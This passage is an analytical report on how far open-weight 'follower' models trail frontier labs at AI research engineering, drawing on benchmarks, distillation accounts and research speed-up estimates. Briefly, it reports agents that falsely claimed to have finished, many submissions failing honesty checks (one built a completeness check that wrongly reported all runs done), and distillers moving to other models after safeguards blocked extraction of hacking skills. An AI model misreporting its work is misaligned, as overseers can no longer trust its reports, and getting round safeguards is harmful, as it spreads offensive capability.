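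The two groups also worked differently. GPT-5.4 made 586 training attempts over the 28 pairs, and 19% of them improved the result. It tended to run quick experiments on a few hundred examples, and it often left the setting that determines when a model stops writing unchanged, so its models kept writing after they should have stopped. GLM-5.2 made only 140 attempts, and 41% of them improved the result. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 of its 28 runs, which the rules allow if the teacher runs locally. Gao and colleagues note that this is a fairly simple way to raise a score, so part of DeepSeek's lead may come from this one method.

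Harnesses have kept improving. *TrainExplorer* is a harness in which one agent proposes a training strategy from a library of over 300 papers, another carries it out, and a third works out which change made the difference. It raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7 to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Codex CLI. Software around the model can therefore add seven points, about the gap between GPT-5.4 and the models released a month later. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol, because only GLM-5.2 had the better harness.

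### A test that followers can practise for

PostTrainBench is public, its website publishes full records of earlier runs, and training a model directly for it takes few resources. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, on 324 recorded sessions of stronger models training language models on other tasks. This raised its score from 13.1 to 30.0, level with GLM-5.2. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to raise the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 from 36.6 to 48.2 on a smaller, six-task version of the test.

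These models learned to post-train small models better, but a developer's post-training runs are far larger and have no single target. A model that has practised the standard recipe may also be little help when the recipe fails. Almost all of the followers' progress since March has been in the range that Rank and colleagues expected to be easy. Nobody has yet shown whether followers can keep up between 35 and 50.

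Followers look weaker on a newer and harder test, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), in which agents build six parts of the AI development process almost from scratch. In the pretraining task, an agent gets a basic training program, eight million web documents and four of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It has 12 hours to choose a design and train a language model that predicts unseen text as well as possible. In another task, it has to build a reinforcement-learning system that teaches a model to fix software. The agents have no internet access, so they can't look up existing methods, and the test appeared in November, too late for the tested models to have been trained on it.

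Zhou and colleagues compare each result with a system built by human engineers and combine the six comparisons into an index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and matched or beat the human-built system on every task. The three closed models averaged 1.01. The open-weight models averaged 0.53, even though each ran in both Claude Code and Codex. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored below all three closed models.

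On this evidence, followers are much weaker than the current frontier at building training systems, but their lag could still be no longer than in other skills. Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, and Zhou and colleagues tested no closed models from the spring. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash easily beat GPT-5.5 on PostTrainBench and lost to much newer models on these six tasks. One would expect both results from a follower a few months behind. Running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the same tasks would show whether the lag is longer when there is no recipe to follow.

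## Do followers trail further at replicating papers and open-ended research?

On Singularity-Bench, followers did badly when they had to build training systems without a recipe. Open-weight models also score well below the best closed ones on other tests that leave the method to the agent. But these tests seldom include older frontier models, so the gaps are hard to convert into months. On the hardest tests, the leaders fail too. It is therefore unclear whether followers lag further behind in this kind of work than in other skills.

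### Rebuilding a paper from its text

OpenAI's benchmark *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 AI papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the text of each paper and some clarifications from its authors, but it may not look at their code. It has to write its own code, run the experiments and submit a script that regenerates the results. A human expert would need at least several days for each paper.

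When the agent finishes, the testers run its script on a fresh computer, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results. An AI judge then checks the work against a list of requirements that the agent never sees. OpenAI's researchers wrote the list for each paper with one of the paper's authors, and the lists contain 8,316 requirements in total. A requirement may be that the code for an experiment looks correct, that the experiment ran, or that the result matches the published one.

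The requirements form a tree. The judge passes or fails each item at the bottom, and each branch above gets a weighted average of the scores below it,

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose a paper has two main findings, and the first has twice the weight of the second. An agent that meets half the requirements for the first and all of them for the second scores (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/3, or 67%. Agents also get partial credit for correct code they never managed to run. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human graders on 83% of the requirements.

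The table shows the scores from April 2025. Each model had up to 12 hours and three attempts per paper.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that prevents early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

R1 scored 6% on PaperBench, which was higher than GPT-4o's score but less than a third of the score of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released three months before R1. R1's lag was therefore at least three months. It would be seven months if the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Starace and colleagues didn't test, could also have scored 6%. R1's general lag was 4.3 months, so its lag on PaperBench could be anywhere from about one month shorter to three months longer than that.

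R1's score may also understate its ability. Every model except Claude often quit early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. When the harness made o1 keep working, its score almost doubled, and o3-mini's more than tripled. Starace and colleagues didn't run R1 that way.

Even the leading models scored well below human researchers. On three of the papers, people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper. o1 reached 26.6%. It led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

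R1 is too old for its score to show how far the followers of 2026 trail at replication. Newer PaperBench scores would also need careful reading. Models trained since 2024 may have learned from the original authors' code, most of which is online. Testers also have a reason to prefer PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version in which the judge only reads the code and nobody runs it, since a single o1 attempt at all 20 papers in the full test cost about $8,000. o1 scores 43.4% on Code-Dev, but its scores there correlate only weakly with its scores on the full test (a correlation of 0.48), so comparing one model's Code-Dev score with another's full score would be misleading.

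### Running code that already exists

CORE-Bench (Siegel et al., 2024) sets an easier version of the problem. The agent gets a paper's code and has to run it and recover the results. It might have to install old versions of software, find the right script among dozens and fix whatever has broken since publication. Research engineers do this when they build on someone else's work.

Followers could do well on CORE-Bench but badly on PaperBench if their main weakness is working out details that a paper omits. If they lagged equally on both, the problem would more likely be general unreliability on long tasks. We can't distinguish between these explanations from R1's PaperBench score alone.

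AstaBench, a suite of 11 tests from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, includes a 37-task version of CORE-Bench. Its more than 2,400 problems also cover literature searches, data analysis and complete research projects. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested 57 agents and found that those using closed models scored far higher than those using open ones. The best open-source agent with an open-weight model scored 11.1%. GPT-5 scored 44.0% in a simple general-purpose harness, and Asta v0, a system with specialised tools for each kind of task, scored 53.0% using closed models.

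Weaker models trailed partly because they took more steps or got stuck in loops. This could make them more expensive as well as less accurate. Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemini Flash cost 3 to 25 times less per token (a word or piece of a word) than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but an agent using them could cost twice as much.

However, the gap between 11.1% and 53.0% is weak evidence about today's followers. The 11.1% came from Llama 4 Scout, a fairly small model from the American company Meta, run in a different harness from GPT-5's. Comparing it with Asta v0 also mixes differences between the models with differences between the tools around them. And much of the suite tests literature searches, which involve little research engineering.

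The most relevant part of AstaBench is SUPER-Expert, in which agents set up and run machine-learning experiments from published code. All but two of the agents scored below 25%. GPT-5 scored 41%, about 25 points more than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. A follower that matched o3 would therefore have trailed GPT-5 by about 25 points while being four months behind, which is about the same as R1's general lag. So even a large gap in scores on this test needn't mean an excess lag.

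### When the instructions leave out the method

NIBench directly tests how much models depend on instructions. It has 56 tasks in neuroimaging, the analysis of brain scans, and each comes in two versions. Both versions state the scientific goal, supply the scans and specify the required output. One also includes a protocol that lists the software, steps and settings. The other instead has an instruction to use the software's standard settings wherever the goal leaves a choice open.

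Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *NIBench*, ran 11 closed and eight open-weight models on both versions. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| | With protocol | Without protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| Best open-weight model | 0.845 | 0.658 |
| Gap | 0.149 | 0.291 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best closed model both with and without the protocol. The best open-weight model was a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 when models had the protocol, and a 27-billion-parameter version when they didn't. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.09 for the closed models and 0.38 for the open ones.

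The open models had the most trouble when they had to plan several steps. Without the protocol, the three best scored 0.14 lower on tasks that need one tool and 0.61 lower on tasks that need a sequence of tools. They could carry out many of the steps but often couldn't work out which steps to take. AI research tasks are usually underspecified too. A research lead might ask an engineer to find out why a model forgets its earlier training, without saying which experiments to run. If followers lack the know-how to fill in such gaps, tests with detailed instructions will make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

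The doubling of the gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because Opus 5.5's score with the protocol was already nearly perfect. Without the protocol, Opus 5.5's shortfall from a perfect score grew more than eightfold, from 0.006 to 0.051, while the best open model's shortfall only doubled. In log-odds, the gap between them narrowed from 3.4 to 2.3. That calculation is fragile too, because it depends on the one task that Opus 5.5 didn't fully solve with the protocol. Removing the instructions made a bigger practical difference to users of the open models, but we can't conclude that it revealed a bigger gap in ability.

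There are also good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to followers in AI research. Neuroimaging has its own software and conventions, and a model could be bad at using these but good at training neural networks. The open models were small enough for Zhong and colleagues to run on their own machines. They included none of the large models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, and one, gpt-oss, came from OpenAI. The test therefore compared small models with large ones more than followers with leaders. All the models ran in a framework built on Anthropic's agent software, and each model ran only once on each version.

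Some of the missing know-how can also be written down. In another experiment, models worked through 28 of the tasks and wrote notes on what they learned. On the other 28 tasks, Z.ai's small GLM-4.7-Flash scored 0.363 with its own notes and 0.452 with notes written by Claude Opus 4.8.

Larger followers do better on a related test in biomedicine. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gives agents the data from recent studies and checks whether they reach the published results. With data and tools, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 94.7% of the tasks, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81.3%. GLM-5.3 beat one of the four closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which passed 74.7%. The test has only 25 tasks, so GLM-5.3 trailed GPT-6 Astra by about three.

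The gap seems smaller still for summarising existing research. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) found that open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were competitive with closed ones at drawing conclusions from health studies. However, their developers don't disclose when the training data ends, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

### Research that leaders can't do either

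Open-ended research goes further than replication because the agent also has to come up with the method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the code from five prize-winning or highlighted papers and removed each paper's new method. It kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods that the paper had improved on. An agent had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent a method that beat the older ones.

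An agent running GPT-5 managed this in one of 15 runs, three on each paper. In that run, it produced a method for explaining a neural network's predictions about data that change over time. The method beat even the original researchers' method on one of the paper's two measures and fell short of the older methods on the other, for an average improvement of 11.5% over the older methods. Across all the runs, the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the required experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, running in their developers' own harnesses, were similarly unreliable.

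The agent lacked ideas, but it also struggled when it was given them. In some runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea behind the missing method. On two of the papers, it got the idea working but still scored below the older methods. On another, it correctly planned a system to generate extra training data, but the system never produced any. The agent's own ideas also had little variety. On a task about teaching a network new things without erasing old ones, more than 20 runs produced variations on the same approach.

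Newer frontier models have failed at open-ended AI research too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way.

Results like these can't show whether followers lag further, because when a test is too hard for every model, all the scores bunch near zero and hide differences in ability (a floor effect). Suppose a follower were as good as GPT-5 on ResearchGym, with a 1 in 15 chance of success on each run. It would still have a 36% chance of failing all 15 runs, since (14/15)^15 ≈ 0.36. A much weaker model would almost certainly fail them all.

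A difference in ability that is obvious on a moderately hard task can go undetected on a very hard one. A gap of 1.4 in log-odds might mean success rates of 67% and 33% on the moderately hard task, but only 2% and 0.5% on the very hard one. With 15 runs each at those lower rates, both models would score zero about two times in three, so a tie at zero doesn't show that the follower has caught up.

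Counting the steps a model completes can reveal differences between models that counting finished projects would miss. On AstaBench's full research projects, the best agents finished about 70% of the steps on average but completed every step in at most 5% of projects.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit and included followers. Ten scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers and listed what each had to establish to succeed. The agents had no time limit, and the testers restarted them up to five times if they hadn't finished. GPT-6 Astra judged the results with separate lists of criteria for the science and for honesty, such as whether the reported numbers matched the experiment logs.

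None of the 135 submissions met all the criteria, and 114 failed the honesty check. Some of these failures probably came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then built a completeness check from that program's list, and the check reported that all 41 runs had finished.

The share of individual criteria that each model met is much more informative:

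| Model | Scientific criteria met | Honesty criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 84% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 52% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 54% |

All three followers scored below all six American models on the scientific criteria. They also failed more often to show that their work was original and took account of earlier research (34 of 45 submissions, compared with 29 of 90 for the American models). DeepSeek's extra time didn't make up for this. Its typical run lasted 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

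GPT-6 Astra judged its own work as well as its rivals', which may have helped it, but this wouldn't explain why the followers also lost to every Claude model. GLM-5.3 may have been at a disadvantage because it ran in a general-purpose harness, while the others ran in harnesses built by their own developers. Most of the 15 problems were in physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Lee and colleagues class only three as machine learning, though some of the others use it as a tool, for example to predict the energies of molecules.

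The followers' lag on the scientific criteria is hard to estimate because the oldest American model in the comparison, Opus 4.8, came out only a few months before Kimi K3. K3 scored lower than Opus 4.8, so its closest match is probably an older model. K3's lag would be about five months, the same as its general lag, if that model came out in February 2026, and a few months longer if it came out in late 2025. On honesty, DeepSeek's model matched Opus 4.8 and beat Opus 5, so it shows no sign of an unusually long lag there.

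## What makes research-engineering skill spread to followers, or stay with the leader?

The best follower models come close to the frontier on research tasks that a computer can score, but they do worse when they have to choose the method themselves. This may partly reflect how their developers acquire the skill. Developers can train their models on a leader's outputs, have them practise on automatically scored tasks, copy published methods, or hire people who have done the work elsewhere. Leaders can block some of these routes and have advantages that none of the routes fully passes on.

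### Learning from a leader's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In its original form, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. After the words "the loss spiked, so I lowered the", a teacher might give "learning" a probability of 80% and "batch" 10%. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)),

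where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each possible next word x and q(x) is the student's. Companies that sell closed models hide most of these numbers, so outsiders have to work from text alone, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains. They collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student to predict them word by word.

The answers are most useful if they include the reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three closed models. It then scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. The gain was much smaller on MATH, a much harder set, where it scored 12% to 16% with worked solutions and 11% with final answers alone. A bigger model might learn more, and Kimi K3 has about 900 times as many parameters.

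Distillation can also transfer research-engineering skill directly. Gao and colleagues showed this by training a small Qwen model on 324 recorded sessions, few enough that a follower could collect them without attracting much notice.

### How much distillation goes on

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, while Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million, largely aimed at coding and tool use.

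The numbers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. The daily averages below are calculated by taking "between May and July" to mean three full months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
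| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign targeted agentic tasks, software engineering, kernel development and long tasks, which cover much of research engineering. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic counted 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Either the traffic grew quickly after that or Anthropic later traced more accounts to Alibaba.

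Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its counts. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in February, according to Just Security. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. Some Chinese researchers also describe the practice openly. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, cites a 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models.

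### How much it explains

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

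Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, thinks distillation matters less than it used to. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he argues that developers use it mainly for early fine-tuning, which gives a model its first examples of how to reason or act. They then have to generate and filter more data and run a lot of reinforcement learning, and this later work now accounts for more of the final performance. He expects distillation to help most when developers enter a field where they have little experience.

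Teachers' outputs are also harder to use than they look. Lambert notes in his Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse. He still thought the February campaigns were big enough to help. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model he worked on. He considered DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Anthropic later counted 80 times as many in two weeks.

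The scale of the campaigns doesn't show how much they helped. As thezvi points out, Moonshot would distil even if the benefit were small. The volumes that Anthropic reported in February also don't match the PostTrainBench results from March. MiniMax had collected the most data, but its model scored lower than Moonshot's and Z.ai's. Z.ai's model scored highest, though Anthropic hadn't yet accused Z.ai of distilling. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic may have missed some campaigns and developers may have saved the data for later models.

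People also disagree about which models Moonshot distilled. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, and thezvi thinks Fable was probably the main source. But Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, and Lambert thinks that was too late to have had much effect. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot sent most of the requests in one ten-day sample to Opus models, which partly supports Lambert's view.

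thezvi also cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pretraining is about eight months behind the frontier, with its post-training closer. One would expect that pattern if distillation were important, since it helps mostly after pretraining. But reinforcement learning also comes after pretraining, so the pattern can't tell the two apart. Distillation has probably given followers a quicker start on agentic coding, but the evidence that it is the main reason they have caught up is thin.

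### Practising on tasks that score themselves

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can compute the score automatically for tasks such as writing kernels or reducing a training run's loss. A follower can therefore train on these skills without access to a stronger model.

In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens or weakens attempt i in proportion to

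Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score of the group. Suppose a model writes four kernels. One gives wrong answers and scores 0, and the others run at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.8 times the original speed. The average is 1.0, so training makes the first approach less likely, leaves the second alone, and makes the third and especially the fourth more likely.

When reinforcement learning compares each attempt's score with the average, a model learns nothing if every attempt fails, because all the scores are the same. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has only a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 tries, compared with 56% for a model that succeeds on 5%. Distillation can therefore matter a lot at the start by raising the success rate, even if reinforcement learning produces most of the eventual skill.

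scaling01 suggests that Chinese models have improved quickly partly because popular benchmarks test visible skills that suit this kind of practice. Kimi K3's frontier-level result on KernelBench would fit that explanation, but Moonshot could also have distilled kernel-writing from another model.

Practice takes more computing power when each attempt runs for hours. Suppose a kernel attempt uses one chip for a minute, and a post-training attempt uses one for ten hours, as on PostTrainBench. Sixteen attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would take about 270 GPU-hours for the kernels and 160,000 for the post-training tasks. With 1,000 chips, a follower could finish the kernels in 16 minutes but would need almost a week for the post-training tasks. It would also need chips to run the model being trained. Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating attempts uses most of the computing power in reinforcement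 learning, and that a developer can't substitute another model's attempts.

### Published methods and hiring

Followers can also read papers, study open code and copy what works. Copying takes fewer resources than discovery because someone else has already run the failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the companies with the most computing power have made many of the important discoveries, such as scaling laws and reasoning models, which others can then replicate. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide what to try.

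Written advice can improve a model's research engineering too, as AutoTrainess did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But followers can only copy what leaders publish. Some of the most useful know-how is probably still private, such as the details Anthropic had METR cut from its assessment.

Followers also make their own discoveries. Moonshot says that new network designs, along with better data and training methods, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. Leaders can read about these designs, so publication helps them too.

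People can carry unpublished knowledge between companies, such as which promising ideas failed at full scale. But lower pay makes it harder for Chinese followers to hire from the leaders. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Lambert thinks Chinese and Western developers have similar access to talent overall. That could be true even if few people with recent experience at a leading company move to a follower.

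### What leaders can keep

Long practice runs favour developers with more chips, but the chips are only useful if developers have good tasks to run on them. A realistic research environment includes a large codebase, data, tools and a reliable way to score the result. natolambert says that finding tasks, especially ones with carefully designed environments, is now often the hardest part of making fine-tuning data.

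A leader can build training environments from records of its own past work. For example, it could take a training run that failed last year, restore the code and logs to the day before an engineer found the fault, and ask a model to find it. The records show which explanations the engineer ruled out and whether her fix worked on a larger model. A follower reading the published paper would see only the final method. Nobody has published how much such records improve a model, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

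Followers can use a leader's models to build substitutes for the leader's experience. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop reinforcement learning environments, and that Z.ai used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi used Claude to reconstruct software developers' working environments from recorded conversations. Building these substitutes is easier than running years of experiments, but they can't include failures that only the leader has seen.

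A leader can also keep its best model to itself. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from late February 2026, and the model's April release was restricted. Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, became publicly available on 9 June. For about three and a half months, Anthropic could therefore learn from Mythos Preview's outputs while most competitors couldn't. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or the later Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the general public.

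Such delays may be common. When K3 came out in July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which they released in September. Anthropic was also holding back three finished models in November.

Restricting one model works less well if another company sells something similar. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that even ending distillation completely would be only a temporary setback. It predicts that small independent developers would suffer most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

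### Followers' engineers can use leaders' models

A follower's research isn't necessarily held back by having a weak model, because the follower's engineers can use a better one. For example, they can pay for access to Claude and use it to debug a training run. This helps them immediately, but unlike training their own model on Claude's answers, it may never teach that model the skill.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build internal infrastructure for developing models and to research network designs, and that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used it to write distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. These are ordinary research-engineering jobs. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* cites a Financial Times report that Ant Financial and ByteDance employees reach Claude Code through cloud services, Singapore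 subsidiaries or software that hides their location. None of these accounts shows how much of the companies' research depends on Claude.

Judging by the dates, access could matter a lot. scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost as highly as Mythos Preview, so an engineer at a follower who could use Fable 5 in June was about three and a half months behind Anthropic's own staff. On scaling01's trend line, Chinese models won't reach that level until March 2027, so a follower that lost access would wait about nine months longer.

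Anthropic already prohibits much of this use. It doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. It can also require users to verify their identity if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. Claude Code still became popular with programmers in China, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (July 2026).

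Some followers have restricted their own access to leaders' tools. The Indian Express' *Alibaba to ban employees using Claude Code from July 10* reports that Alibaba classified Claude Code as high-risk and told staff to use its own product, Qoder. Anthropic had put code in Claude Code that could flag users in China or linked to Chinese companies, which an employee described as an experiment to prevent account abuse and distillation. A follower also has good reason not to show its research code to a competitor.

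Governments could tighten the limits. The US restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but had lifted the restrictions by early July. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over covert, industrial-scale distillation. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their models. Stopping a follower's engineers from using those models may be even harder, because a small team needs far fewer accounts than a distillation campaign.

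### Telling the routes apart

Reinforcement learning works better for research engineering than for skills that are hard to score, such as judging whether a research question is worth asking. If followers gain skill mainly this way, they should be closest to the frontier on kernels and small training runs and further behind on open-ended research. K3's KernelBench result fits this, but the wide gap between Chinese and American models on AutoLab's CUDA tasks doesn't, unless followers had practised only on standard neural-network kernels. Testing the same models on newly written kernels, for neural networks and for other uses, would show whether skill with neural-network kernels carries over to others.

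Distillation favours skills that leaders' models readily demonstrate. These models will write training code for most customers, but their safeguards block a lot of offensive hacking, so a follower that relies on distillation should do better at research engineering than at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds this pattern in K3, which scored 32.2% on the Chrome exploit test, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models with their safeguards turned off. But K3's low score could instead reflect a weakness in the long, careful reasoning that exploits require. GLM-5.3 is another reason to doubt the distillation explanation, because Epoch AI found it six to seven months behind on cyber tasks even though Z.ai had targeted American models' hacking skills before releasing it.

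Changes in followers' access to a leader's reasoning offer a better test. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If followers depend heavily on that reasoning, models they train on data collected since then should fall further behind in agentic coding but not on tasks that can be scored automatically. An unchanged lag in agentic coding would suggest that distillation had mattered less, provided the followers hadn't switched to distilling another model.

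Skills spread more easily through publication when people can write them down. Researchers could test how much published methods matter by giving leaders' and followers' models the same library of papers and instructions. If the gap closed, the followers' models had mostly lacked public knowledge. If it stayed the same, the cause would more likely be private know-how or a general weakness at long tasks.

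Engineers' use of a leader's model is harder to detect, because it needn't change how the follower's own model scores on any research test. It would instead affect how quickly the follower improves its next model. If that improvement slowed soon after the engineers lost access, while the follower had as many chips and staff as before, the engineers had probably been relying on the leader's model for part of their research.

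## How much does AI speed up research at leaders and followers today?

A gap in research-engineering skill affects the race between developers only if the skill speeds up their own work. OpenAI and Anthropic now hand a large share of their research work to AI. The research speed-up (how many times faster research goes with AI than without it) is harder to measure, but it is probably well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers have reported. MiniMax has made similar claims about its own model, but they don't show whether followers get less help from AI than leaders do.

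### Share of work and speed of work

Suppose a project takes 100 days without AI, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. It goes 3.6 times faster, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of k, the speed-up for the whole project is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k).

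This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole system. Even if AI did its 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

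AI's share of the work also depends on how one counts it. In the example, AI does 80% of the work measured in the days it originally took, but only 29% (8 of 28 days) measured in the days it takes now. If researchers spend the time they save on experiments they wouldn't have bothered with before, AI's share goes up but progress may hardly change. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten the wait for training runs to finish.

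### Anthropic's index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

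In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of it was at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation level. Claude is therefore grading its own contribution. The line between close direction and supervision is also unclear, so a slightly more generous evaluator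 could move many tasks from AL3 to AL4.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures show that Claude's role is growing quickly, but they are consistent with a wide range of speed-ups. The table treats the percentages as shares of working time, with 26% at AL4, 64% at AL3 and the remaining 10% no faster than before. Its speeds are made up for illustration.

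| Speed of AL3 work | Speed of AL4 work | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5 times faster | 1.3 |
| 1.5 times faster | 5 times faster | 1.7 |
| 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 2.9 |

Most of the work is at AL3, so the result depends heavily on how much time people save when they direct Claude closely. The rise in AL4's share of the work from under 1% to 26% could also have had a modest effect. If all the work that moved to AL4 was at AL3 in February, the speeds in the middle row imply that the move raised the overall speed-up from 1.4 to 1.7, or by about a fifth.

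### OpenAI's research intern

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

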